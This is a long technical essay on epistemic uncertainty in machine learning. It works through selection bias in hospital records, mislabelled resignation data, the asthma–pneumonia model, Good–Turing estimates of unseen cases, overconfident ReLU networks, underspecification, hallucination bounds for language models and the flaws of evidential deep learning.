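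A large i.i.d. sample is good evidence about the distribution that produced it, so with enough records the hospital could learn how common each kind of patient is in its archive. It still wouldn't know how those patients differ from the ones who arrive for treatment.

### One archive with two possible histories

Suppose that 1 in 200 of the archived patients with a particular set of symptoms was in danger. The hospital may have kept every file. Or an ambulance may have taken most of the patients in danger to a specialist clinic, along with their files, so that only one in ten of their files is left in the archive.

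If the archive is complete, a new patient with these symptoms has a 0.5% chance of being in danger. If files are missing, there were really ten patients in danger for each one in the archive, so 10 of every 209 patients with these symptoms were in danger, or about 4.8%. With a loss of 100 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless admission, the tool should admit patients whose chance of being in danger is above about 1%. So it should make these patients wait if the archive is complete and admit them if files are missing.

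More files from the archive can't settle which history is true. Whichever it is, the next file with these symptoms has a 1 in 200 chance of describing a patient in danger, and so does the millionth. Bayes' theorem gives

odds that files are missing, after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | files missing) / P(evidence | archive complete).

For another file from the same archive the fraction is 1, so even a million more files would leave the odds unchanged. A Bayesian can still act, and should admit these patients if she thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that files are missing. But she has to get that probability from something other than the files.

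The engineers could use the front desk's log to check whether files are missing. If they are, the log lists 209 arrivals with these symptoms for every 200 files, and the engineers can correct for the gap simply by counting each patient in danger ten times.

### Checking Young's proof

Young's example with the two rooms is an extreme version of the same problem. Observations in room A are coin tosses unrelated to a hidden switch, while observations in room B show the switch's setting. Write J for the setting, D for the data from room A, and Y for the next observation in room B. The standard way of splitting uncertainty about Y is

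H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if J were known. The last term is the epistemic part, which learning J would remove.

The data D from room A have the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1, so D and J are independent. J therefore keeps its probability of one half however large D is. Since Y equals J, the total uncertainty about Y stays at one bit. Anyone who knew J would know Y, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. A single observation in room B equals J, so it would reduce the total uncertainty to zero.

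The proof is sound. Its corollary is that some uncertainty isn't aleatoric, doesn't shrink with any amount of further training data, and disappears after one observation from elsewhere. (Readers who look up the corollary will find the phrase "deployment-distribution data". Young uses it for further draws from the distribution behind the training data, which is the opposite of what "deployment" means in the triage example.)

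The proof is exact only if the training data never include room B. The claim about a single observation also assumes that room B has no noise. If one reading in ten there is wrong, the observer is 90% sure of the setting after one reading and about 99.9% sure after three that agree.

A further assumption, which matters more in practice, is that the observer knows there is a switch and that room B shows it. But a hospital manager who has never suspected that files are missing has no reason to ask for the front-desk log.

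More data can even increase the measured uncertainty about points outside the range the data came from. In one of Young's simulations, two hypotheses about a curve agreed within the range of the training data and differed beyond it. As the training set grew from 2 points to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at a point outside that range rose by about a quarter, from a small starting value. Roughly speaking, each hypothesis made more definite predictions as the data accumulated, so the disagreement between them became clearer.

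Varshney and Alemzadeh avoid the error that Young criticises, because they define epistemic uncertainty as coming from missing knowledge that somebody could get "in principle", even if collecting it is impractical. Anyone could in principle walk into room B. Young anticipates this defence and replies that it concedes the point, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one is allowed to collect. Many systems also respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more examples from the same source, whatever definition their designers accept.

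The "in principle" definition is also hard to reconcile with the remark that a distribution "cannot be known". Varshney and Alemzadeh call this a form of epistemic uncertainty, so by their own definition somebody could in principle learn the distribution. The most charitable reading is that nobody can learn it from the samples, as in room A.

### Employees who hadn't left yet

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM team that built a model to predict which employees would resign in the next six months. The team used personnel and pay records, labelling people who had resigned as leavers and everyone still employed as stayers. Some of the stayers were about to resign, so their labels were wrong.

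Suppose there are 1,000 records, 100 of people who have resigned and 900 of current employees. The true share of leavers is 12% if 20 of the 900 are about to leave and 30% if 200 are, but the records are identical in both cases.

The harm may be limited. If every leaver is equally likely to have left already, the model's probabilities are all too low by the same factor, but its ranking is still right, so a manager who can afford 50 raises would offer them to the right people. But if engineers leave as soon as they decide to, while sales staff wait for their annual bonus, more of the sales staff's labels will be wrong, and the model will underestimate their chance of leaving by more than it does for engineers. Adding the records of another 10,000 employees from the same day wouldn't reveal this, but checking the same 900 people six months later would.

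Hospitals have a similar problem with billing records, because some patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have no code for it. *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data* treats records without a code as unlabelled instead of counting them as patients without sepsis, which avoids training the model on wrong labels. It doesn't show how many sepsis cases have no code. Estimating that requires either an assumption about which patients get a code or someone to read the patients' files.

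The IBM data contained another misleading pattern. Some employees had joined when IBM bought the company they worked for, and their contracts required them to stay for a fixed period. In the training data, features related to these terms correctly predicted that people would stay, but the prediction would stop being correct once the period ended. The resignation records alone don't distinguish an employee who has to stay from one who likes the job. The team noticed the pattern because it had insisted on a model with readable rules, and someone who knew about the acquisition could then explain it.

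### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large health-care project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) describes eight methods, which the researchers built using data from 9,847 hospital patients and tested on another 4,352. One program in the project learned the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

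Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the same 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They explain that the rule reflected a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The new model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that better care explains the last two patterns too.

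Testing did not reveal the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. A model that had not learned the asthma rule would probably have scored slightly worse on the test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every asthmatic patient received intensive care and 8% of them died. If they had stayed at home, 8% might still have died, or 30% might have. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases, even with a million more patients, as long as doctors kept sending every asthmatic patient to intensive care.

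*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) describes the error as answering the wrong question. The data could show how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the researchers wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. They had explicitly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but asthmatic patients were an exception.

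In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the missing quantity is instead the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care. That would give a fairer ranking of how ill people are, but it isn't quite what the admission decision needs either, because a hospital choosing between a bed and home treatment should consider how much a patient's risk differs between the two. A very ill patient may have a high risk in both places and gain little from admission.

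The model is right for some purposes. Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should include the asthma pattern, because it makes the forecasts more accurate.

For admission decisions, Caruana and colleagues suggest editing the model by hand, either removing the asthma term or making it raise the predicted risk. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* objects that the edited model is still built for the wrong question. The edit also requires a number that can't be estimated from the data. Removing the term treats an asthmatic patient like an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which is far too optimistic if 30% of asthmatic patients would die at home. Caruana says that deleting the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem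 either, probably because the records also list wheezing, which a model can use to partly infer who has asthma.

Even the intensive-care explanation isn't certain. The doctors told the researchers that it was "probably" right, and Caruana adds that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of these patients were in intensive care, so access to it can't explain the difference. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, reports that hospitalised patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death than those without it. Both papers concern other diseases, and the sepsis figures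 don't adjust for differences such as age, so this is weak evidence about pneumonia. It does suggest that a plausible explanation of how the data arose still needs checking.

### Crises with no known date

Sometimes people can recognise each kind of situation but don't know how often it will occur. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, studies models that face a mixture of calm periods and crises. If the model's error rate within each kind of period stays the same, then

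future error − training error = (future share of crises − training share of crises) × (error in crises − error in calm periods).

The same formula applies to the triage tool, with the rare condition in place of crises. If the tool gets every patient with the condition wrong, the difference is (0.05 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.02), or about 0.049, which is the rise from 2% to 6.9% at the referral centre.

Poudel also proves a lower bound on the error rate when the training data contain no crises. Suppose crises involve a kind of case that never occurs in calm periods. In one possible world the right answer for these cases is always yes, and in another it is always no. Any learning method will, on average, get at least half of them wrong in one of the two worlds, no matter how many calm days it has seen. If the crisis cases make up 5% of future cases, that adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the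 error rate.

Poudel then tested the theory on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the Nikkei 225. A statistical model sorted the days into calm and crisis by their returns and volatility. Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise the next day, then tested them on the following two years. There were 84 of these test periods.

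For each period, Poudel calculated a mismatch penalty by multiplying the change in the share of crises by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell crises from calm days. When the calculation used the actual future share, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the gap between future and training error. (A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the periods by penalty and by gap size gives the same order.) When it used an estimate from the training data instead, the correlation was 0.084, with a 95% interval from −0.097 to 0.272, so there may be no relationship.

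Poudel concludes that crises are obvious in hindsight and invisible in foresight. That may be true, but neither correlation is strong evidence for it. The correlation of 0.729 is partly a result of how the gap and the penalty are calculated. Poudel calculates the gap from the formula above, using error rates from the later years, instead of comparing errors in the training years with errors in the later years. Both the gap and the penalty are therefore products that contain the change in the share of crises, and two products with a common factor tend to rise and fall together even if their other factors are unrelated. The penalty's other factor stayed around 0.93, so the penalty was almost proportional to the change in share.

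The 0.084 has a different problem. The calculation should have used the future share of crisis days, but it used the probability that a calm day is followed by a crisis day. If that probability is 1% and a crisis day has a 4% chance of being followed by a calm one, 20% of days will be crisis days in the long run. With 20% in the training data and 1% as the estimate for the future, the penalty would indicate a large mismatch even if the next two years were exactly like the past. The theory is also about the next day, whereas the test covered two years. A better forecast of the crisis share may or may not improve on 0.084, since eight years contain about 2,000 trading days but perhaps only a few separate crises.

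### Choosing what to find out

New evidence can help only if it would probably look different depending on which possibility is true. Before paying for any, the hospital can ask what it would expect to see if files were missing and what it would expect to see if they weren't. Another 10,000 files from the archive wouldn't help, because they would probably look the same in both cases.

Finding out how the sample came about is usually the easiest option. It may take only a conversation with the records clerk, a look at some contracts or a meeting with the doctors. Sometimes this gives the correction directly, as with the front-desk log. In the pneumonia case, it showed the researchers which question they couldn't answer from their data, but not how many asthmatic patients would die at home.

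An experiment could answer that. If doctors sent 60 randomly chosen asthmatic patients home, about 5 would die if home treatment were as good as hospital treatment, and about 18 if the 30% figure were right. The result would be fairly clear, but in the second case about 13 more patients would have died. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. A company has more freedom to experiment. IBM wanted its predictions partly to decide whose salary to raise, and it could test whether raises keep employees by giving raises to a random half of those at risk of leaving.

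The compromise is often to use data from another source, such as the records of a hospital that treats more pneumonia patients at home. But the doctors there may send home only the mildest cases, which would give the new sample its own selection problem. Records from a hospital that had to send people home because it ran out of beds would be more informative, since chance would have played a larger part in who went.

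None of this helps much in predicting the date of the next financial crisis. Nobody can run the experiment, and price data from more countries adds few independent examples of crises, because markets often fall together. Someone who has to use a model can at least calculate its error for each crisis frequency they consider possible.

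## When the training sample leaves parts of the input space empty

A training sample has sparse coverage when it contains few or no cases from part of the space of possible inputs. For example, a hospital's records can, by chance, include no patients of some rare kinds, even if the hospital keeps every file and its new patients follow the same probability distribution as those in its records.

Two rules that differ only on patients with a condition absent from the training sample have the same empirical risk, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) can return either. The choice depends on the method's inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that determine its predictions where there are no data. A nearest-neighbour method copies the answer of the most similar past patient. A straight-line rule extends the trend among the other patients. A decision tree sorts patients into groups with a series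 of yes-or-no questions and gives a new patient the most common answer in their group.

Every method needs an inductive bias to make predictions for patients who aren't in the records. The bias often works well. If no past patient was exactly 71 with a pulse of 93, it is sensible to treat a new patient who is like patients of 70 and 72. The bias becomes a hazard when the method treats two patients as similar but they differ in a way that matters for the prediction. Structural risk minimisation doesn't solve this, because its preference for smaller sets of rules is also an inductive bias, and the simpler rule may be the one by which the patient is wrongly sent home.

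### Estimating how much is missing

A condition that affects 1 patient in 10,000 is absent from 10,000 records with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.368,

or about 37%. Suppose there are 1,000 such conditions and nobody has more than one of them, so that together they affect 10% of patients. About 368 of the conditions will be absent from the records, and about 3.7% of future patients will have one of those 368. Since each absent condition could be "urgent" or "can wait", there are 2^368 ways to fill the gaps, and all of them fit the records equally well.

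In a bad case, the tool learns the right answer for every condition in its records and gets all the others wrong. It then makes no errors on rare conditions in training, but errs on the 3.7% of future patients who have an unseen condition. (This doesn't violate the generalisation bound, because a set of rules flexible enough to do this contains at least 2^1,000 rules, and for 2^1,000 rules the bound allows a gap of about 0.19.) A test on 1,000 fresh patients would include about 37 people with an unseen condition, so the average error rate would reveal the problem. But about 330 of the 368 unseen conditions would also be absent from the test.

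The hospital doesn't know how many rare conditions exist or how common they are. It can still estimate the 3.7%, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953:

share of future cases of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / sample size.

Each of the 1,000 conditions has a probability of about 0.368 of appearing in exactly one record, so about 368 conditions will appear once. Dividing 368 by 10,000 gives about 3.7%.

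This works because each record can be treated as a new patient and compared with the other 9,999. The patient's condition is unseen among those records exactly when it appears only once in the full pile. With n records, a condition with frequency p adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected share of unseen cases and p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected estimate, which is almost the same.

In this example, the estimate will usually be within half a percentage point of the truth. A margin that holds for every distribution has to be much wider. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), use a margin of 3√(ln(4/δ)/n), which at 95% confidence is 6.3 percentage points for 10,000 records and 0.6 for a million.

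The Good–Turing estimate measures how often unseen cases will occur, not how well the tool will handle them. It is 3.7% whether the tool handles all these patients correctly or sends them all home. If a missed emergency has a loss of 100, these patients could add between 0 and 3.7 to the average loss per patient.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same kind of case. If each exact combination of age, pulse, blood pressure and complaint counts as a separate kind, nearly every record is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If cases are grouped only by main complaint, the estimate may be close to zero. Choosing between these definitions means deciding which differences between patients matter, and nobody has the data to decide that for an unseen condition.

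### An employee in Australia

In the IBM project on resignations, Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion. If the data contain nobody similar, a prediction for this employee must rely entirely on inductive bias.

The data may include many Australians and many people who have waited a long time for a promotion, but almost nobody in both groups. In an invented example, 5% of Australian staff resign within six months, as do 30% of staff who have gone more than ten years without a promotion. For an employee in both groups, a decision tree that splits only on country predicts a 5% chance of resignation, and one that splits only on time since promotion predicts 30%. The employee's own record hardly helps to choose between them. If the employee stayed, the first tree gave that outcome a probability of 95% and the second gave it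 70%, so the record favours the first by less than 1.4 to 1. The IBM team had a person inspect records like this one.

Many combinations of features are rare because the number of possible combinations grows so fast with each added feature. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways, so 10,000 records cover at most 1% of them. Varshney and Alemzadeh similarly argue that surgical robots and self-driving cars face too many possible outcomes for even "mild coverage". Most combinations may never occur, however, and an empty region matters for safety only if a future case might fall in it.

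One way to look for the gaps that matter is to list in advance what the data should contain. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, propose this for self-driving cars that have to recognise emergency vehicles. They compare the training images with an ontology of the subject, which is a structured list of the kinds of thing in it and how they vary. This could reveal, for example, that a dataset has no fire engines. The comparison finds gaps only in categories that somebody thought to list. The Good–Turing estimate also covers kinds that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't identify them.

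### Confidence where there are no data

Many classifiers output a confidence with each answer, and a hospital that uses one to identify urgent cases might plan to have doctors check only the low-confidence answers. Confidence typically rises with distance from the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the model classifies as urgent from the others. Varshney and Alemzadeh think this approach is reasonable where there are many training cases. The boundary there runs through the area where urgent and non-urgent cases overlap, so patients near it are hard to tell apart. In an empty region, inductive bias alone may determine where the boundary runs, and they call distance from it "fairly meaningless" there.

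Suppose a tool has learned from patients with pulses between 50 and 150, and computes the probability of danger at pulse x as

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 120)/10)).

This gives about 95% at a pulse of 150 and more than 99.99999% at 300, even though the records contain no pulse near 300 and such a reading most likely comes from a faulty sensor.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, behave in the same way. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score of every class changes at a constant rate along any straight line. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never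 leaves. In that region, the class whose score grows fastest gains an ever larger lead over the others. Confidence depends on the differences between scores, so it approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, unless two classes have identical rates of change in some region, which Hein and colleagues think hardly ever happens in a normally trained network.

A radial basis function network has the opposite tendency. The score for each class is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training cases. The scores are therefore nearly equal far from all of those cases, and with ten classes the confidence in each is close to 10%. Neither kind of network has training data in that region, so the difference in confidence comes from the design of the network.

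The proof for ReLU networks assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with ordinary images. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of these classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise. When they trained it to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence, its confidence fell to 26% on house numbers and 10% on random noise. It stayed at 76% on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object.

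These were small networks by present standards, and later work has shown how to avoid the extreme case. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far enough from the data. But a patient whose condition is missing from the training data may still have an ordinary age, pulse and complaint. Such a patient isn't far from the data in the sense of either theorem, so neither applies to her.

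### Fifty networks with the same score

Data from the early days of an epidemic can leave open the most important question, which is how large the epidemic will become. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If cases grow by about 10% a day, β could be 0.3 with D equal to 5, or 0.15 with D equal to 20. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30%.

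D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the same epidemic model to introduce their main idea. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. In the pneumonia data, every accurate model would have learned the misleading asthma pattern. With an underspecified procedure, by contrast, only some accurate models have a defect of this kind, and the test score doesn't show which ones.

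D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classification networks identically except for the random seed, which sets a network's starting values among other things. On test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the networks got 75.9% right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of these images, they got 19.7% right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Any two networks typically disagreed on 16% of the original test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

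They found similar patterns in other areas:

- Ten models for detecting eye disease from photographs of the retina differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test.
- Fifteen models for predicting kidney injury, trained on records from a set of 703,782 patients, had nearly equal scores. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed some blood tests, the scores fell and spread out. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.
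- A hundred language models got between 96.0% and 96.5% on a test of what pronouns refer to. The correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. Within most skin types, ten models that classify skin conditions differed no more than chance would explain, and D'Amour and colleagues call those results exploratory. Part of the language study replicated earlier work by other researchers, who had found that models with nearly equal accuracy on a test of logical inference differed greatly on harder versions of it. D'Amour and colleagues confirmed this and found that the seed for the first, general stage of training also mattered.

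Underspecification explains why these results vary better than it explains their average. All 50 image networks did badly on pixelated images, and picking the best one would recover only a few of the 56 points they lost. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of networks the procedure could produce, so their method underestimates the problem. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that any network with the same test score would handle pixelated images well.

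Ten triage tools, each with a 2% error rate, may treat the same unseen condition differently. If the hospital chose between them using only the test score, the random seed would determine how its tool treats that condition.

### Facts that appear only once

The cases missing from a language model's training data include facts. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements, such as a wrong date of birth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect the frequency of hallucinations to the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model (a model after the first stage of training) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

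The argument adds to the Good–Turing estimate an assumption about what happens in the unseen cases. About 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared in the training text. Nothing else in the text indicates the date, so the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. It could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but the first stage of training rewards matching the statistics of the training text. If the text usually gives a date, a model that usually declined to give one would match it badly.

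The exact theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the sample, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. A small δ means that answers the model assigns a high probability are about as common in its output as in the training distribution. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples it is negative, so it is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about s, so nobody can improve the bound much without further assumptions.

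The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that questions in use follow the same distribution as those in training, and that each fact has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to every other fact. The last assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for the side effects of drugs, because similar drugs often have similar side effects and a model could use that to make a good guess. Real text also violates the assumption that examples are independent. If fifty newspapers reprint an obituary, the birthday in it appears fifty times, and the share of facts seen once may understate how many are missing.

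*Innovation* (2026) gets a related bound by starting from the model's output. Suppose that a model produces statements absent from its training data at rate u, and that at most K of the M possible unseen statements are true. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now just the allowed chance of failure), its hallucination rate is at least

u · (1 − K/(δM)).

If 1 in 1,000 unseen statements is true and 10% of the model's output consists of unseen statements, the hallucination rate is at least 9.8% with 95% probability. The proof roughly assumes that the training data don't make any unseen statement more likely to be true than the others. This assumption excludes much of what people want from a model, which is correct inference, such as working out a sum that nobody has written down.

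Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, so none of this shows that the chatbots people use have to hallucinate. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is badly calibrated in their sense. Later stages of training can also move a model away from calibration. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on how developers score models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score.

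Some theoretical settings don't allow an algorithm to decline to answer. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that are given examples from an unknown language and must keep producing sentences in it. For any chosen hallucination rate, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, no matter how little of the language its output covers. These collections were constructed to prove what is possible, and it is unclear how closely human languages resemble them.

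### Whether more data fill the gaps

Varshney thought that applications with billions of data points have little epistemic uncertainty. When the uncertainty comes from sparse coverage, whether this is true depends on how the rare cases are distributed. In both columns of the table below, 10% of patients have a rare condition, but the second column has 100 times as many rare conditions, each 100 times as rare.

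| Records | Unseen share with 1,000 conditions | Unseen share with 100,000 conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 9.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 3.7% |

Collecting a hundred times as many records solves the problem in the first column but leaves the second hospital in the same position the first one started in. Real data probably contain both kinds of condition, and rarer ones too, so each increase in sample size would fill some gaps and leave others.

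D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 image networks with 30 copies of a larger one pretrained on about 300 million images. Accuracy on pixelated images rose from 19.7% to 55.5%, and its standard deviation fell from 2.4 points to 0.8. Two copies of the larger network disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 51% for two of the smaller networks. On images with very low contrast, accuracy also improved, but its standard deviation rose from 0.8 points to 1.9. More data and a larger network helped a great deal here, but the results still depended on the seed.

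Language models train on far more text than any hospital could collect, and Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This is one anecdote, but their theory predicts this kind of failure for facts that appear rarely in the training data.

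DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", for a different reason. Counting letters follows a rule, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, reliably counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was a worse model for the task. A better inductive bias can therefore remove failures where there is a pattern to find, but an arbitrary fact has to come from the training data or be looked up. Search reduces hallucinations, but a model can still guess when the search finds nothing.

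## Whether a model can be trained to report its own ignorance

A wrong guess does less damage if the model also indicates that it is guessing, which an output of 50% doesn't do. The triage tool may give a patient a 50% chance of being in danger because half of the many similar past patients were in danger, or because its records contain nobody like her. The first case is like the coin that the laboratory tossed a hundred thousand times, and the second is like the coin that nobody has examined. The hospital has a reason to distrust the number itself only in the second case.

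One proposal is for the model to output a distribution over probabilities, as in the example of Miss Julie's tennis matches. The distribution would be concentrated near 50% for the first patient and spread out for the second. Engineers would train such a model in the usual way, by choosing the predictor with the lowest average loss. If this worked, risk minimisation would cover epistemic uncertainty, and Varshney's claim would be much weaker.

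### Why full certainty gets the lowest loss

Ordinary training can teach a model to output probabilities that match real frequencies. Under the log loss, the loss on a prediction is −ln of the probability the model gave to what happened. If 30% of patients with some description are in danger, a model that outputs q for them has an expected loss of −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3, the true frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

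Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, asked whether the same method works one level up. Write θ for a possible probability of danger, Q(θ) for the weight the model gives it, and y for what happens to the patient. Several research groups had proposed the loss

L(Q, y) = Σ Q(θ) · L(θ, y),

which is a weighted average of the losses that the individual values of θ would have incurred. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The best Q therefore puts all its weight on the single θ with the lowest loss on the records, which is the share of past patients who were in danger. If the records contain two such patients, one of them in danger, the loss is lowest when the model is completely certain that the probability is exactly 50%. It is lowest at the same place when the records contain a million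 patients and half of them were in danger.

Suppose a model expresses doubt by putting half its weight on a 0.1 probability of danger and half on 0.9. If the patient is in danger, the two losses are 2.30 and 0.11, which average 1.20. A model that puts all its weight on 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Both models have the same average losses if the patient isn't in danger, so expressing doubt adds about 0.51 to the loss either way. Bengs and colleagues simulated between 10 and 100,000 coin tosses and found that the distribution with the lowest loss showed no uncertainty at any sample size.

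A designer can instead average the probabilities first and apply the loss to the result. Both models average 50%, so both then have a loss of 0.69. Training no longer favours certainty, but it doesn't favour honesty either, since every distribution with the same average gets the same loss.

### Evidential deep learning

The best-known methods of this kind are called evidential deep learning. For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs two positive numbers that describe a distribution over θ. They can be read as counts of imaginary past patients, some in danger and some not. Outputs of 1 and 1 make every probability equally likely, while 500 and 500 put nearly all the weight close to 50%. These methods are attractive because a single network produces both the prediction and its uncertainty, without the heavy computation that Bayesian methods need.

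*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 such methods. Ten average the losses, and six average the probabilities before computing the loss. Most add a penalty to keep the network from becoming too certain. The penalty is often a measure of how far Q is from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a weight λ that the designer chooses.

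The penalty creates uncertainty, but the amount has little to do with what the records contain. Take a group of patients with the same description, of whom a share f was in danger. With the log loss and a penalty for each record, a general formula that Bengs and colleagues quote gives the best distribution as

Q(θ) ∝ θ^(f/λ) · (1 − θ)^((1−f)/λ).

The number of patients doesn't appear in this distribution. A Bayesian who began by thinking every θ equally likely would hold exactly the same distribution after seeing 1/λ patients. With λ = 0.01, the tool will always report the uncertainty of someone who has seen 100 patients, whether the records contain 2 patients or 2 million.

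Bengs and colleagues require, at a minimum, that uncertainty shrink as the sample grows and vanish in the limit. They prove that the penalised loss violates one requirement or the other if λ is too large or too small, though their proofs may not rule out a range of values in between. Lowering λ as the data accumulate would help, but then the designer would be setting the uncertainty by hand. The penalty does a little better in their simulation than in their theory. With λ = 0.1, the uncertainty about a fair coin fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, on a scale that goes up to about 10. These figures are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole sample instead of once per record. With the log loss and λ = 1, applying the penalty once is equivalent to using Bayes' theorem.

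Evidential methods can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues found that these methods' output doesn't match how much an ordinary network's prediction would vary if it were trained on a fresh sample. But a program can detect unfamiliar inputs if it ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, even if the amounts are wrong. Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, likewise conclude that these methods are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at measuring uncertainty, and that they succeed in practice despite measuring it poorly. Some are trained directly to detect unfamiliar inputs, using a penalty on examples the designer chose as unfamiliar. This training may help little with other kinds of unfamiliar input, as Hein and colleagues found after training on noise.

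### Whether another loss would work

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a loss that might avoid these problems by making it best to state one's true distribution over θ, as the log loss does for a single probability. They conclude that there seems to be none. Their theorems don't cover every conceivable loss, but a short argument from their definitions extends the result to all of them.

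Imagine that a laboratory technician knows a coin is fair, and that a visitor thinks every bias equally likely. Both consider heads and tails equally probable on the next toss. For any report that either of them might make, they therefore expect the same loss, whatever the loss function. If the technician's honest report were the only one with the lowest expected loss for her, it would be the only one for the visitor as well, and he would do best to claim her knowledge. (One of the theorems goes further and excludes losses for which honesty merely ties for best. As stated, this seems too strong. With two outcomes, the squared error of the average probability meets the theorem's conditions, and honesty does tie for best.)

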